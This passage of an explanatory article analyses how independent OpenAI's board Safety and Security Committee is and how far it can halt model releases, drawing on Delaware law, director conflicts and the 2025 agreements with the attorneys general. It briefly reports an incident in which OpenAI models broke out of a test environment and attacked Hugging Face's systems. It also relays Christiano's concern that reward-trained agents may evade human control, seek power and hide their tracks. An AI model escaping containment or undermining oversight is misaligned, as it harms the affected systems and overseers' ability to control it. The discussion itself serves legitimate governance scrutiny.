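# Board safety committees at frontier AI companies and their independence from management

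## Boards, committees and independence from management

A board safety committee is a group of directors whom the full board has asked to oversee the safety of the company's products. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, have started to set up such committees or similar arrangements, largely because they must repeatedly decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. The executives who usually make that decision are also responsible for the company's revenue and for keeping up with fast-moving competitors, which is an obvious reason to give someone else a say.

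OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, have different arrangements. For each company, the question is whether the body responsible for safety can overrule management (the chief executive and other executives who run the company day to day) or only advise it. Much of the answer depends on ordinary company law, mostly Delaware's, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are all incorporated there.

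### Board and management

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which normally chooses the chief executive and the other senior officers. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board unless its founding charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives the board, not the stockholders, the power to manage.

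In a company of any size, management runs the business under the board's direction. Most directors serve part-time and have other jobs. They pick the chief executive, approve the budget and the largest deals, and leave the rest to management. Legally, the board delegates this authority and can take it back. It can dismiss a chief executive, forbid a product, or reserve a whole class of decisions for itself. Directors also have a legal duty to monitor serious risks, including safety risks. But a board can stop a launch only if it knows about it, and it gets most of its information from the managers it is supposed to oversee.

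### What a committee may decide

Full boards handle detailed work poorly, so they delegate it. Section 141(c) has one version for corporations formed before July 1996 and a more permissive one for newer companies, including all those discussed here. Under the newer version, a board may set up a committee of one or more directors and, through a board resolution or the bylaws (the company's internal rules), give it nearly all of the board's authority. Executives can be members only if they are also directors. Unless the company's documents set other numbers, more than half the members must be present, and a majority of those present decides. On a committee of four, three members are enough to hold a meeting, and two of those three can make the decision.

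There are two exceptions. A committee cannot approve, or recommend to stockholders, anything on which the statute requires a stockholder vote, such as a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation (the founding charter). It may, however, deal with the election and removal of directors. It also cannot adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw. Releasing an AI model falls under neither exception. A Delaware board may let a committee make the final decision on every release, so if a safety committee can only advise, that is the board's choice.

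Because of the exception for bylaws, a committee whose powers rest on a bylaw cannot strengthen that bylaw or protect it from change, so someone else always controls the terms on which the committee exists.

Section 141 also applies to nonprofit corporations unless their founding charters provide otherwise. This matters for OpenAI, whose committee belongs to a nonprofit.

### How a board can take the power back

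Under section 141(c), a board's power to remove a committee's members or dissolve the committee is implied by its right to create one. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, read the section this way in February 2024 in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. The bank had agreed by contract that its founder's nominees would hold a proportionate share of the seats on every board committee. The court struck that term down because the section lets the board create committees and choose their members, and the contract took that decision away from the directors.

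The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 20 January 2026 because the challenge came too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the justices did not decide whether the contract broke section 141(a), so the ruling's reasoning may still stand. A newer provision, section 122(18), allows a company to sign such governance agreements with its stockholders, as long as the same terms would be lawful in its certificate of incorporation. The board therefore controls its committees by default, but it can now agree to give up some of that control.

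How secure a committee's powers are depends a good deal on which document grants them. A board can repeal its own resolution at its next meeting. Bylaws may be harder to change, depending on who can amend them. A change to the certificate of incorporation generally needs a stockholder vote, and a change to a contract needs the other party's consent. The board may also be able to overrule a committee's decisions without changing its powers. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a guide for business owners, describes the full board as able to overrule an executive committee's actions.

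Courts set some limits on stripping a committee of its power. Conrad Black controlled the newspaper group Hollinger International through a holding company, and planned a sale that would have given the Barclay brothers control of the group's *Telegraph* newspaper without their buying it from Hollinger International. An account of the case on Mondaq describes how the group's board formed a committee of every director except Black, his wife and a confidant, and how the committee tried to prevent the deal. Black then had the holding company rewrite the bylaws. The Court of Chancery struck down the new bylaws because they were inequitable in purpose and effect, stripping an independent committee of its power, and Delaware Litigation (2005) records that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2005. Black had also misused confidential company data and kept the board from considering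 a strategic opportunity. The case gives committees good protection against an attack in bad faith, but much less against a board that decides honestly, and by a proper vote, to dissolve its committee.

### What "independent" means

If the board controls the committee, the directors' ties to the executives matter. Stock exchanges have the most widely used test of director independence. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and allows only independent directors on its audit, compensation and nominating committees. It does not require a safety committee. Companies in which a single holder has more than half the votes for directors may opt out of the independent-majority requirement and the rules on nominating and compensation committees.

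For a director to count as independent, the board must first decide that the director has no material relationship with the company. Some ties then rule a director out whatever the board thinks:

- The director has worked for the company in the past three years, or a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time.
- The director or a close relative has received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company within any twelve months of the past three years. Fees for serving on the board do not count, and neither does a relative's pay for an ordinary, non-executive job.
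- The director works for another firm, or a close relative is an executive there, and that firm's payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's own revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the past three years.
- The director or a close relative has certain ties to the company's auditor, or has been an executive at a firm whose compensation committee included one of the company's current executives.

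Close relatives include spouses, parents, children, siblings, most in-laws, and anyone other than domestic staff who shares the director's home.

Under the 2% threshold, the chief executive of a bank with $20 billion in revenue could qualify as independent even if the bank paid the company $400 million a year, unless the board judged the relationship to be material. Two of OpenAI's directors run companies that are its customers. David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, joined its boards in July 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that both companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. OpenAI is not a listed company, so the exchange's tests do not bind it. Its agreements with the attorneys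 general of California and Delaware call for a majority of independent directors on the board of its business, but let that board judge whether an outside interest compromises a director.

The exchanges' automatic bars to independence do not include friendship. A board could treat a director's close friendship with the chief executive as a material relationship, but the people deciding this are the director's colleagues and possibly the chief executive's friends as well. Who chose the director also matters little. Exchange rules give independent directors a leading part in nominations, but under section 144 of the Delaware Code, which governs transactions with conflicts of interest, nomination by an interested party is not by itself evidence that a director is not disinterested. At listed companies, the same section presumes that a director who meets the exchange's standard is disinterested,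 and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

The exchange also lets directors who own a great deal of stock count as independent, because its concern is independence from management. That makes sense for executive pay, since a large shareholder has good reason to resist overpaying the chief executive. It makes less sense for a safety committee, because a director with a large holding may be independent of management and still gain from releasing a model early.

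Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and the independence tests don't require directors to have any other source of information. A committee can therefore be independent by every formal measure and still see only the test results that management sends it. NYSE rules address part of this problem for compensation committees, which may hire their own consultants and lawyers and have the company pay for them. A board could give a safety committee the same right, but no exchange rule requires it to.

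### A ladder of powers

How a disagreement with management over a release gets resolved is a more useful guide to a safety body's powers than the company's description of it. Companies use words such as "oversee", "review" and "govern", which can cover very different powers.

| Power | What the body may do | If management disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| To be briefed | See plans and test results, ask questions | Management goes ahead |
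| To advise | Recommend a course to management or the full board | Whoever receives the advice decides |
| To require safeguards | Insist on particular protective measures | Management must add them, then may release |
| To delay | Hold a release for a set time or until management meets a condition | Management waits, then may release |
| To approve or refuse | Give or withhold consent | There is no release without consent |

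An approval right, the last of the five powers, changes the default. Under the first four, a release goes ahead unless the body acts, so a body that is short of time or poorly informed lets models through. With an approval right, the release waits until the body agrees, and management has to bring enough evidence to persuade it. The full board may still be able to reverse the decision, so the source of a power matters as much as its strength.

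Public descriptions of OpenAI's safety committee differ on how much power it has. When the company announced the committee in May 2024, its role was advisory: it would review safety processes for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board (Fortune, 2024). By late 2025, O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, described a committee with authority to halt releases, while its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, spoke of being able to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Requesting a delay is not the same as halting a release, and only the legal documents can settle which description is right.

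### Three kinds of body

A board committee consists of directors and gets its power from the board, which has authority over the chief executive. The committee can therefore, in principle, give management orders.

An internal council is made up mainly of executives and staff, and it reports to management. OpenAI's is called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks, the group assesses which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Such a council often knows far more than any director, and knows it earlier. It may be able to stop a product team, but it cannot stop the chief executive, who can overrule it, replace its members or dismiss them from the company.

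Some checks come from outside the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which has no Meta directors as members, rules on some content decisions, and Meta has agreed to follow those rulings. Public officials can also provide a check. Under terms set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must give the state's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. OpenAI's board cannot dismiss the attorney general, which is an advantage of this arrangement. But outsiders depend on laws or agreements for access to company documents, and a right to advance notice only entitles them to be informed.

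### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells the models. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the Group's shares when the structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. Not For Private Gain noted soon afterwards that the Foundation's right to appoint directors is exclusive but its right to remove them is not. The two boards have mostly the same members. By the count in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on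 the Group's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other two, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose appointment the Foundation announced in September 2026, attend the Group's board only as non-voting observers. The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, so delegation under section 141(c) can give it only powers that the Foundation's board already has. Because the Group is a separate corporation, any right the committee has to stop a Group release must come through the Foundation's control of the Group or from another source, such as a contract.

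A board's clear legal power over management may not be enough if employees refuse to accept its decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had the right to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. All but one of the directors behind what O'Brien calls a "temporary ouster" lost their seats, although nobody had taken away the board's authority to dismiss him.

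## How OpenAI's committee was formed, and how independent its members are

Six months after Altman's return, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left the company. The team had been working on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. One leader, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder of OpenAI and had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. The other, Jan Leike, said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Soon afterwards, in late May 2024, it announced a Safety and Security Committee.

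### A committee with the chief executive on it

Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, presented the committee as the successor to the Superalignment team, which Altman had dismantled. The two had little in common. Superalignment's staff did research that could uncover problems, while the directors on the committee were to review the company's processes and make recommendations.

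Four directors sat on the committee: Altman, board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. After the committee's 90-day review, the full board would consider its recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on those adopted. OpenAI did not promise to publish any that the board rejected.

Altman's membership was the obvious weakness, because he would review processes he was responsible for as chief executive and then sit on the board that received the review. Morris expected this to draw scrutiny, given what Leike had said about the company's leadership. The committee was also starting late, because OpenAI was already training its next frontier model, as it disclosed in the same announcement.

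### The September 2024 change

OpenAI published the results of the review on 16 September 2024 in *An update on our safety & security practices*. The company said it was adopting recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organizations, and a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models. Under the first, the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter would chair it, and the other members would be D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

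Altman was no longer on the committee, but the announcement does not mention him, so it gives no reason for his leaving. The explanations in circulation come from reporters. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that the change was "seemingly" meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest, and O'Brien later wrote that people saw it as giving the committee more independence. These explanations are inferences, but they are probably right, because OpenAI could hardly have called the committee independent with the chief executive on it.

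Taylor also left the committee, which drew less notice. He runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo stayed, although his company also buys from OpenAI. If OpenAI meant to remove committee members with a stake in its business, it did not do so consistently.

The change gave the committee authority to approve the new safety framework and, along with the full board, to delay a release until management dealt with a safety concern. But all four members were still Altman's fellow directors, and he kept his seat on the full board, which shared oversight of launches with the committee. The committee would also still learn about a model's safety evaluations from briefings by the company's leadership.

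OpenAI reported in the announcement that the committee had already examined the safety criteria and test results for its o1 model, but described the committee's independence as still to come. The o1 review therefore seems to have taken place at least partly under the old arrangement.

### The five members

The committee had four members until September 2026, when Paul Christiano became the fifth. OpenAI has announced no change since. The announcements about the committee give no figures for what its members earn as directors, and "not disclosed" in the table below does not mean "none".

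| Member | Board seats | Ties to OpenAI or its market | Equity | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Foundation; non-voting observer at the Group | Co-founder of Gray Swan, which tests AI models | Not disclosed | Machine learning |
| Adam D'Angelo | Foundation and Group | Chief executive of Quora, an OpenAI customer | Shares in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier | Running a technology company |
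| Paul Nakasone | Foundation and Group | None on critics' list of ties | Not disclosed | Cybersecurity and defense |
| Nicole Seligman | Foundation and Group | None on critics' list of ties | Not disclosed | Corporate law |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation; non-voting observer at the Group | Employee from 2017 to 2021; adviser to a US government AI body | Says he has no OpenAI equity | AI alignment |

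Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, he may attend every meeting of the Group's board and see the information it receives about AI safety. O'Brien noticed that the agreement names only Kolter and the attorney general who signed it.

Kolter has known OpenAI's founders for a long time and attended the company's launch party at an AI conference in 2015. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because machine learning was then a small field in which many researchers knew one another. His role as a co-founder of Gray Swan matters more. The firm tests AI models for security weaknesses, so AI developers are its natural customers. This gives him no obvious reason to hurry a release, and a testing firm gains if developers test more. But a contract with OpenAI would give his firm business that OpenAI's management could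 take elsewhere. In September 2024, OpenAI identified him only by his university post. Not For Private Gain (2026) looked for directors' commercial ties and did not list him.

Nathan Calvin, one of OpenAI's sharper critics and the general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter had the right background and seemed a good choice. Calvin had little reason to be generous to OpenAI, which had served him with a subpoena at home while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. He said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. In September 2026 he co-signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the committee had any staff.

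**D'Angelo** has the clearest commercial ties of the five. He co-founded and runs Quora, and Not For Private Gain describes Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, as a major OpenAI customer. Quora needs good terms from OpenAI's management and benefits from having new models to offer.

The New York Stock Exchange's test for business ties does not bind OpenAI, but it helps gauge how serious Quora's tie to the company is. If Quora's revenue were, say, $100 million, the test's limit of 2% of revenue would be $2 million a year, and a major OpenAI customer could easily spend more than that. Quora is privately held and does not publish what it pays OpenAI.

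D'Angelo also owns shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, this emerged from evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreements with the attorneys general. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares in the company too. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing, but it doesn't give the size of D'Angelo's holding or say whether he took part in approving the contract, which would help in judging that charge. The holding matters for the committee's work in any case, because a supplier of computing power does better when OpenAI's products reach more people sooner.

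D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 is also good evidence that he will oppose Altman when he thinks it necessary. He was the only director who voted for the dismissal and kept his seat.

Nakasone and Seligman appear to have fewer conflicts of interest. Nakasone led US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. That experience is relevant to one of the committee's harder subjects, how to stop outsiders from stealing a model. Seligman was an executive vice president and general counsel of Sony. Not For Private Gain lists no commercial ties for either of them. This is some evidence of their independence, since the coalition has every reason to publish a conflict if it finds one, but the list covers business interests and would not include a friendship. Both also sit on the Group's board, where they share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

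Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only AI researcher on the committee. Questioning a safety evaluation often means asking whether the test was hard enough, or whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognized that it was being tested. The other three members had to rely on Kolter or the company's own staff for questions like these.

### Christiano's appointment

The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. After leaving in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation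 (CAISI). CAISI evaluates advanced models, including for capabilities that affect national security.

He does not seem to have given up his government post to join. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI, with a footnote saying he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to the post in the past tense. It also reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, whereas the Foundation said he would only be an observer on the company's board. The Foundation's account is safer to rely on for both points.

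The recusal deals with the most serious conflict of interest. OpenAI had an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to collaborate on research into AI risks and standards, and a director of OpenAI should not be assessing its models, or its competitors' models, for the government. It also means CAISI loses one of its most experienced people for that work. The recusal appears to cover only his duties at CAISI, so it would not keep him out of the committee's decisions.

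Christiano wrote on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now. His employment at OpenAI ended five years before his appointment, well outside the stock exchange's three-year look-back period. He also confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage OpenAI. One commenter worried that he had never mentioned this publicly, since a safety director may one day have to speak out, but found his detailed explanation reasonable.

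Christiano's reasons for joining start from a bleak view of where AI is going. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers would then improve the systems that do the research. If that loop is strong enough, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

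The other half of the argument is that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, so the agents learn to get as much reward as they can. Christiano thinks this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and he thinks recent incidents make the danger more than theoretical. Very fast progress would make the technical problem harder and leave less time to solve it. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these figures are his own beliefs, not the output of a model.

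He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it a good deal by strengthening its safeguards, slowing development where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working on common standards. He asked readers not to take his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He thought the outside world should judge AI developers by behavior and results it can verify.

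This is about as strong a sign of independence as a public statement can be. The director has written that the company is not on track, so he will find it awkward to approve a release on management's word alone. He also wrote that the other committee members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the issues seriously, a more favourable judgement that outsiders cannot check.

Some of Christiano's readers on LessWrong were unhappy with the appointment. One wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways", and took the appointment as a commitment not to talk frankly about AI companies. Another thought that being a director had already softened his tone, while a third found the statement starker than his earlier writing. One defense of the choice was that some people can work inside powerful institutions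 and give up part of their public voice, while others stay outside and keep theirs. Committee members do lose some of that voice. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Christiano may gain influence inside OpenAI but become less useful to anyone trying to judge the company from outside.

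### Two boards with mostly the same people

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the board of OpenAI Group. Two rounds of appointments have since changed the numbers.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the Group's board | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

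OpenAI gives two reasons for the overlap: to make sure the mission and commercial success advance together, and to avoid "fragmented governance". These reasons have some merit. A director who sits on both boards hears about the Group's plans early and does not depend on one board reporting to the other. The two sets of duties also conflict less than one might expect, at least on paper, because the Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to its mission, and a mission-only rule in the Group's charter bars directors from weighing shareholders' profit when they decide on safety and security.

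The Foundation is supposed to check the Group, but directors who sit on both boards help set the Group's budget and commercial plans. If they then refuse a release as members of the Foundation's committee, they may upset plans they approved themselves. The overlap most weakens the Foundation's strongest power, which is to replace the Group's directors at any time, because nine of the eleven people who would vote on this are Group directors themselves.

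In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), an expert named Bartlett expected the safety committee to play a "pretty active role", but considered it a big open question how much the boards would overlap and who would sit on the committee. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was more critical, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, which complicates his claim, but its failure within a week supports his broader point that the nonprofit lacked real control.

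OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require annual training for directors who serve on both boards, covering their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, according to Not For Private Gain. It may help directors notice conflicts, but they still hold both roles, and an officer of the supervised company helps explain the supervisor's duties. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how directors have handled actual conflicts and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

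Even a director who serves only the Foundation has reason to care about the Group's value, because the Foundation's stake in the Group pays for its charitable work. That 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. After a funding round in March 2026, Not For Private Gain estimated it at roughly $190 billion to $220 billion, depending on how much the new shares had diluted it. The Foundation also has a warrant that will bring it many more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A delay that lowers the Group's value therefore costs the Foundation money, although its directors would not personally receive that money.

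### The rule on Foundation-only directors

The agreements with the attorneys general only modestly limit the overlap between the two boards. The Delaware Department of Justice stated that within one year of the restructuring, the Foundation's board must have at least two directors who do not serve on the Group's board, and that one of them must be the committee's chair. Kolter, the chair, already met this condition, so OpenAI needed one more such director by late October 2026.

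The overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group grew for most of the year. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. In early September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the Group's board and that OpenAI still had not named a second Foundation-only director.

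Christiano's appointment met the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics, accepts this but grades OpenAI as having done the minimum and missed the intent. It suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, because it followed an uproar over an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The timing is weak evidence for that, since OpenAI had to fill the place by October anyway. The incident may well have influenced whom OpenAI chose, and if so, it led the company to pick a more critical director than it might have otherwise.

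A better reason to doubt that the rule has achieved much is that it hasn't reduced the overlap between the two boards. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which suggested that a sitting director would leave the Group's board. Instead, OpenAI brought in a new director who serves only the Foundation, so the number of people on both boards stayed at nine. This satisfies the rule as Delaware worded it, because the rule sets a minimum number of Foundation-only directors but doesn't limit the overlap. As the Foundation's board grows, two such directors become a smaller share of it.

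The rule also doesn't cover the other members of the safety committee. OpenAI could have met it with a director who had no part in safety work. OpenAI went further than the rule required by putting Christiano on the committee, and two of the committee's five members now have no seat on the Group's board.

### Six conflicted directors, or one

OpenAI and its critics differ widely on how many directors are independent. In a list that predates the 2026 appointments, OpenAI called every Foundation director except Altman independent. Altman was the only one who worked for the company, so "independent" seems to have meant little more than not being part of management.

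Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market instead, and found them for six of the ten directors who were serving in early September 2026:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds on OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
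- Vélez and Vince run Nubank and BNY, both of them OpenAI customers.

Altman's ties are by far the most serious, although a count of six treats him and Vince alike. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stakes at more than $2 billion, spread over about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and a committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation. BNY is a very large financial company for which OpenAI is one supplier among many, so it is hard to believe that Vince would let an unsafe model through to protect that contract.

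OpenAI's count of independent directors has a different weakness: the company has not explained it, and the agreements let the Group's board judge its own directors' outside interests. Not For Private Gain concedes that the Group has the required majority of independent directors if the test excludes only employees and managers. It has asked OpenAI to publish its standard and name the directors who meet it. The standard also affects who can sit on three committees of the Group's board, because the agreements call for the committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance to be made up entirely of independent directors. In Not For Private Gain's account of the agreements, the Safety and Security Committee has no such requirement, and its only membership rule concerns the chair.

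By the critics' own measure, though, the safety committee is more independent than either board. The six directors on their list hold six of the nine seats on the Group's board and six of the eleven on the Foundation's. Only one of them, D'Angelo, is on the safety committee, though Kolter would be a second member with a tie if his interest in Gray Swan counts as one.

Three of the committee's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also answer for the Group's business. If the committee follows Delaware's default rules and all five members attend, a decision needs three votes, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade at least one of those three in order to stop a release against management's wishes. The Foundation's board decides who sits on the committee, and Altman and eight other directors of the Group hold nine of that board's eleven votes.

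## What gives OpenAI's committee the power to halt a release

Five legal texts determine whether a committee vote binds OpenAI Group. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority in a September 2024 resolution. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware each obtained written commitments about that authority. To carry out these commitments, the Foundation and the Group had to sign a contract, and the Group had to add a clause to its charter. The attorneys general's two documents and the charter are public. OpenAI has not published the resolution or the contract, which would show most directly what the committee can do.

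### The written consent of September 2024

On 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, the nonprofit's directors signed a unanimous written consent. A board can act this way, without meeting, only if every director agrees. Altman was a director, so he must have agreed to whatever powers the consent gives the committee.

One phrase of the consent is public, because the California memorandum quotes it. The committee's authority includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and its controlled affiliates in developing and deploying models. A committee could oversee and review those practices without having the power to halt a release. The rest of the consent may grant that power, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent in November 2025 and again in September 2026.

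In 2024 a resolution of the nonprofit's board was probably enough to give the committee the power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit as then having "management-level" control of the business, so its board could give the business orders or delegate that power to a committee. The restructuring moved the business into a separate corporation with its own board, so the committee needed a new legal basis for stopping a release.

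### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the basis for the committee's power in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, dated 27 October 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charities with assets in California and could have tried to block the restructuring. He agreed not to object, on condition that OpenAI's promises and the information it had given him were accurate. The attorney general and the Foundation are the only parties to the memorandum. If the Group does not act as the Foundation promised, Bonta's claim under the memorandum is against the Foundation.

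The committee's power over releases comes from paragraphs 9 and 11, two of the four paragraphs on safety. Of the other two, paragraph 8 requires the Group's charter to include the mission-only rule, and paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair off the Group's board but lets the chair attend its meetings.

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee at the Foundation, with the authority the written consent gave it. It also requires the Foundation and the Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" over the Group's actions on safety and security. "Effective" could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the committee gets something close to an approval right but short of one. The reference to current practice ties the right to how the committee operated before October 2025, which OpenAI has never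 described in detail. If the committee used to ask for delays and management used to agree, the Group's lawyers could argue that the contract preserves only that arrangement.

Paragraph 11 is much firmer. It says the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release, even when the model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release. By accepting the word "has", OpenAI told the attorney general that the committee already held this power before any new contract. Misstating this to a state's chief law officer would carry real legal risk, so the wording is fairly good evidence that the unpublished consent gives the committee more than a right to oversee and review.

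### Delaware's statement

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued her Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025. Its commitments on the committee match California's almost paragraph for paragraph. In its summary, the Delaware Department of Justice called the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues" and confirmed that it could halt a release even if the release fell within the risk thresholds.

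A second, nearly identical set of promises still has some value. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the people it is supposed to benefit, in this case all of humanity. Both attorneys general are elected, and if a successor in one state lost interest in OpenAI, the other state's commitments would still stand.

### The contract

The contract between the Foundation and the Group, which is not public, lets the committee's authority inside the Foundation limit what the Group may do. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain presumed that OpenAI had complied with this part of the agreements, but noted that the company had disclosed nothing about the right, including whether it was still in place. Bonta should have a copy of the contract, since the memorandum entitles him to receive it and any material amendments promptly.

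Such a contract would very likely be valid, because Delaware's section 122(18) lets a company sign governance agreements with its stockholders, and the Foundation is a stockholder of the Group. Its terms are less certain. A requirement that the Group wait for written consent is much stronger than an approval right under which silence counts as approval after, say, five days. The contract may also have an end date or a clause on who settles disputes.

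The memorandum protects the Foundation's support agreement better than the contract for the approval right. Paragraph 13 requires the Group to supply the Foundation with staff, technology and other support under an agreement that cannot end without the Foundation's written consent. Paragraph 9 has no equivalent provision for the approval right. The Group could not ordinarily cancel a contract on its own, but contracts often contain terms that let one side leave.

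### The mission-only rule

In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that the directors of OpenAI's planned public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one. The attorneys general obtained such a clause, but only for safety and security issues. On those issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule expressly covers matters connected with the committee's decisions. The newsletter Obsolete made the certificate public in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

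The rule restricts directors' reasons for a decision but does not require any particular decision. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI releases a model before a less careful competitor does. A director who mostly wants the revenue could give the same explanation, and disproving it would require meeting minutes or messages that showed the real motive. Not For Private Gain therefore called on the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee had considered only the mission in its important decisions.

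The rule is probably more useful in the boardroom than it would be in court. A director who opposed a profitable release could otherwise face the argument that shareholders' interests had to count for something, but under the rule the company's lawyers have to advise that they count for nothing. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the rule doesn't expressly apply to lobbying.

### The Foundation's special shares

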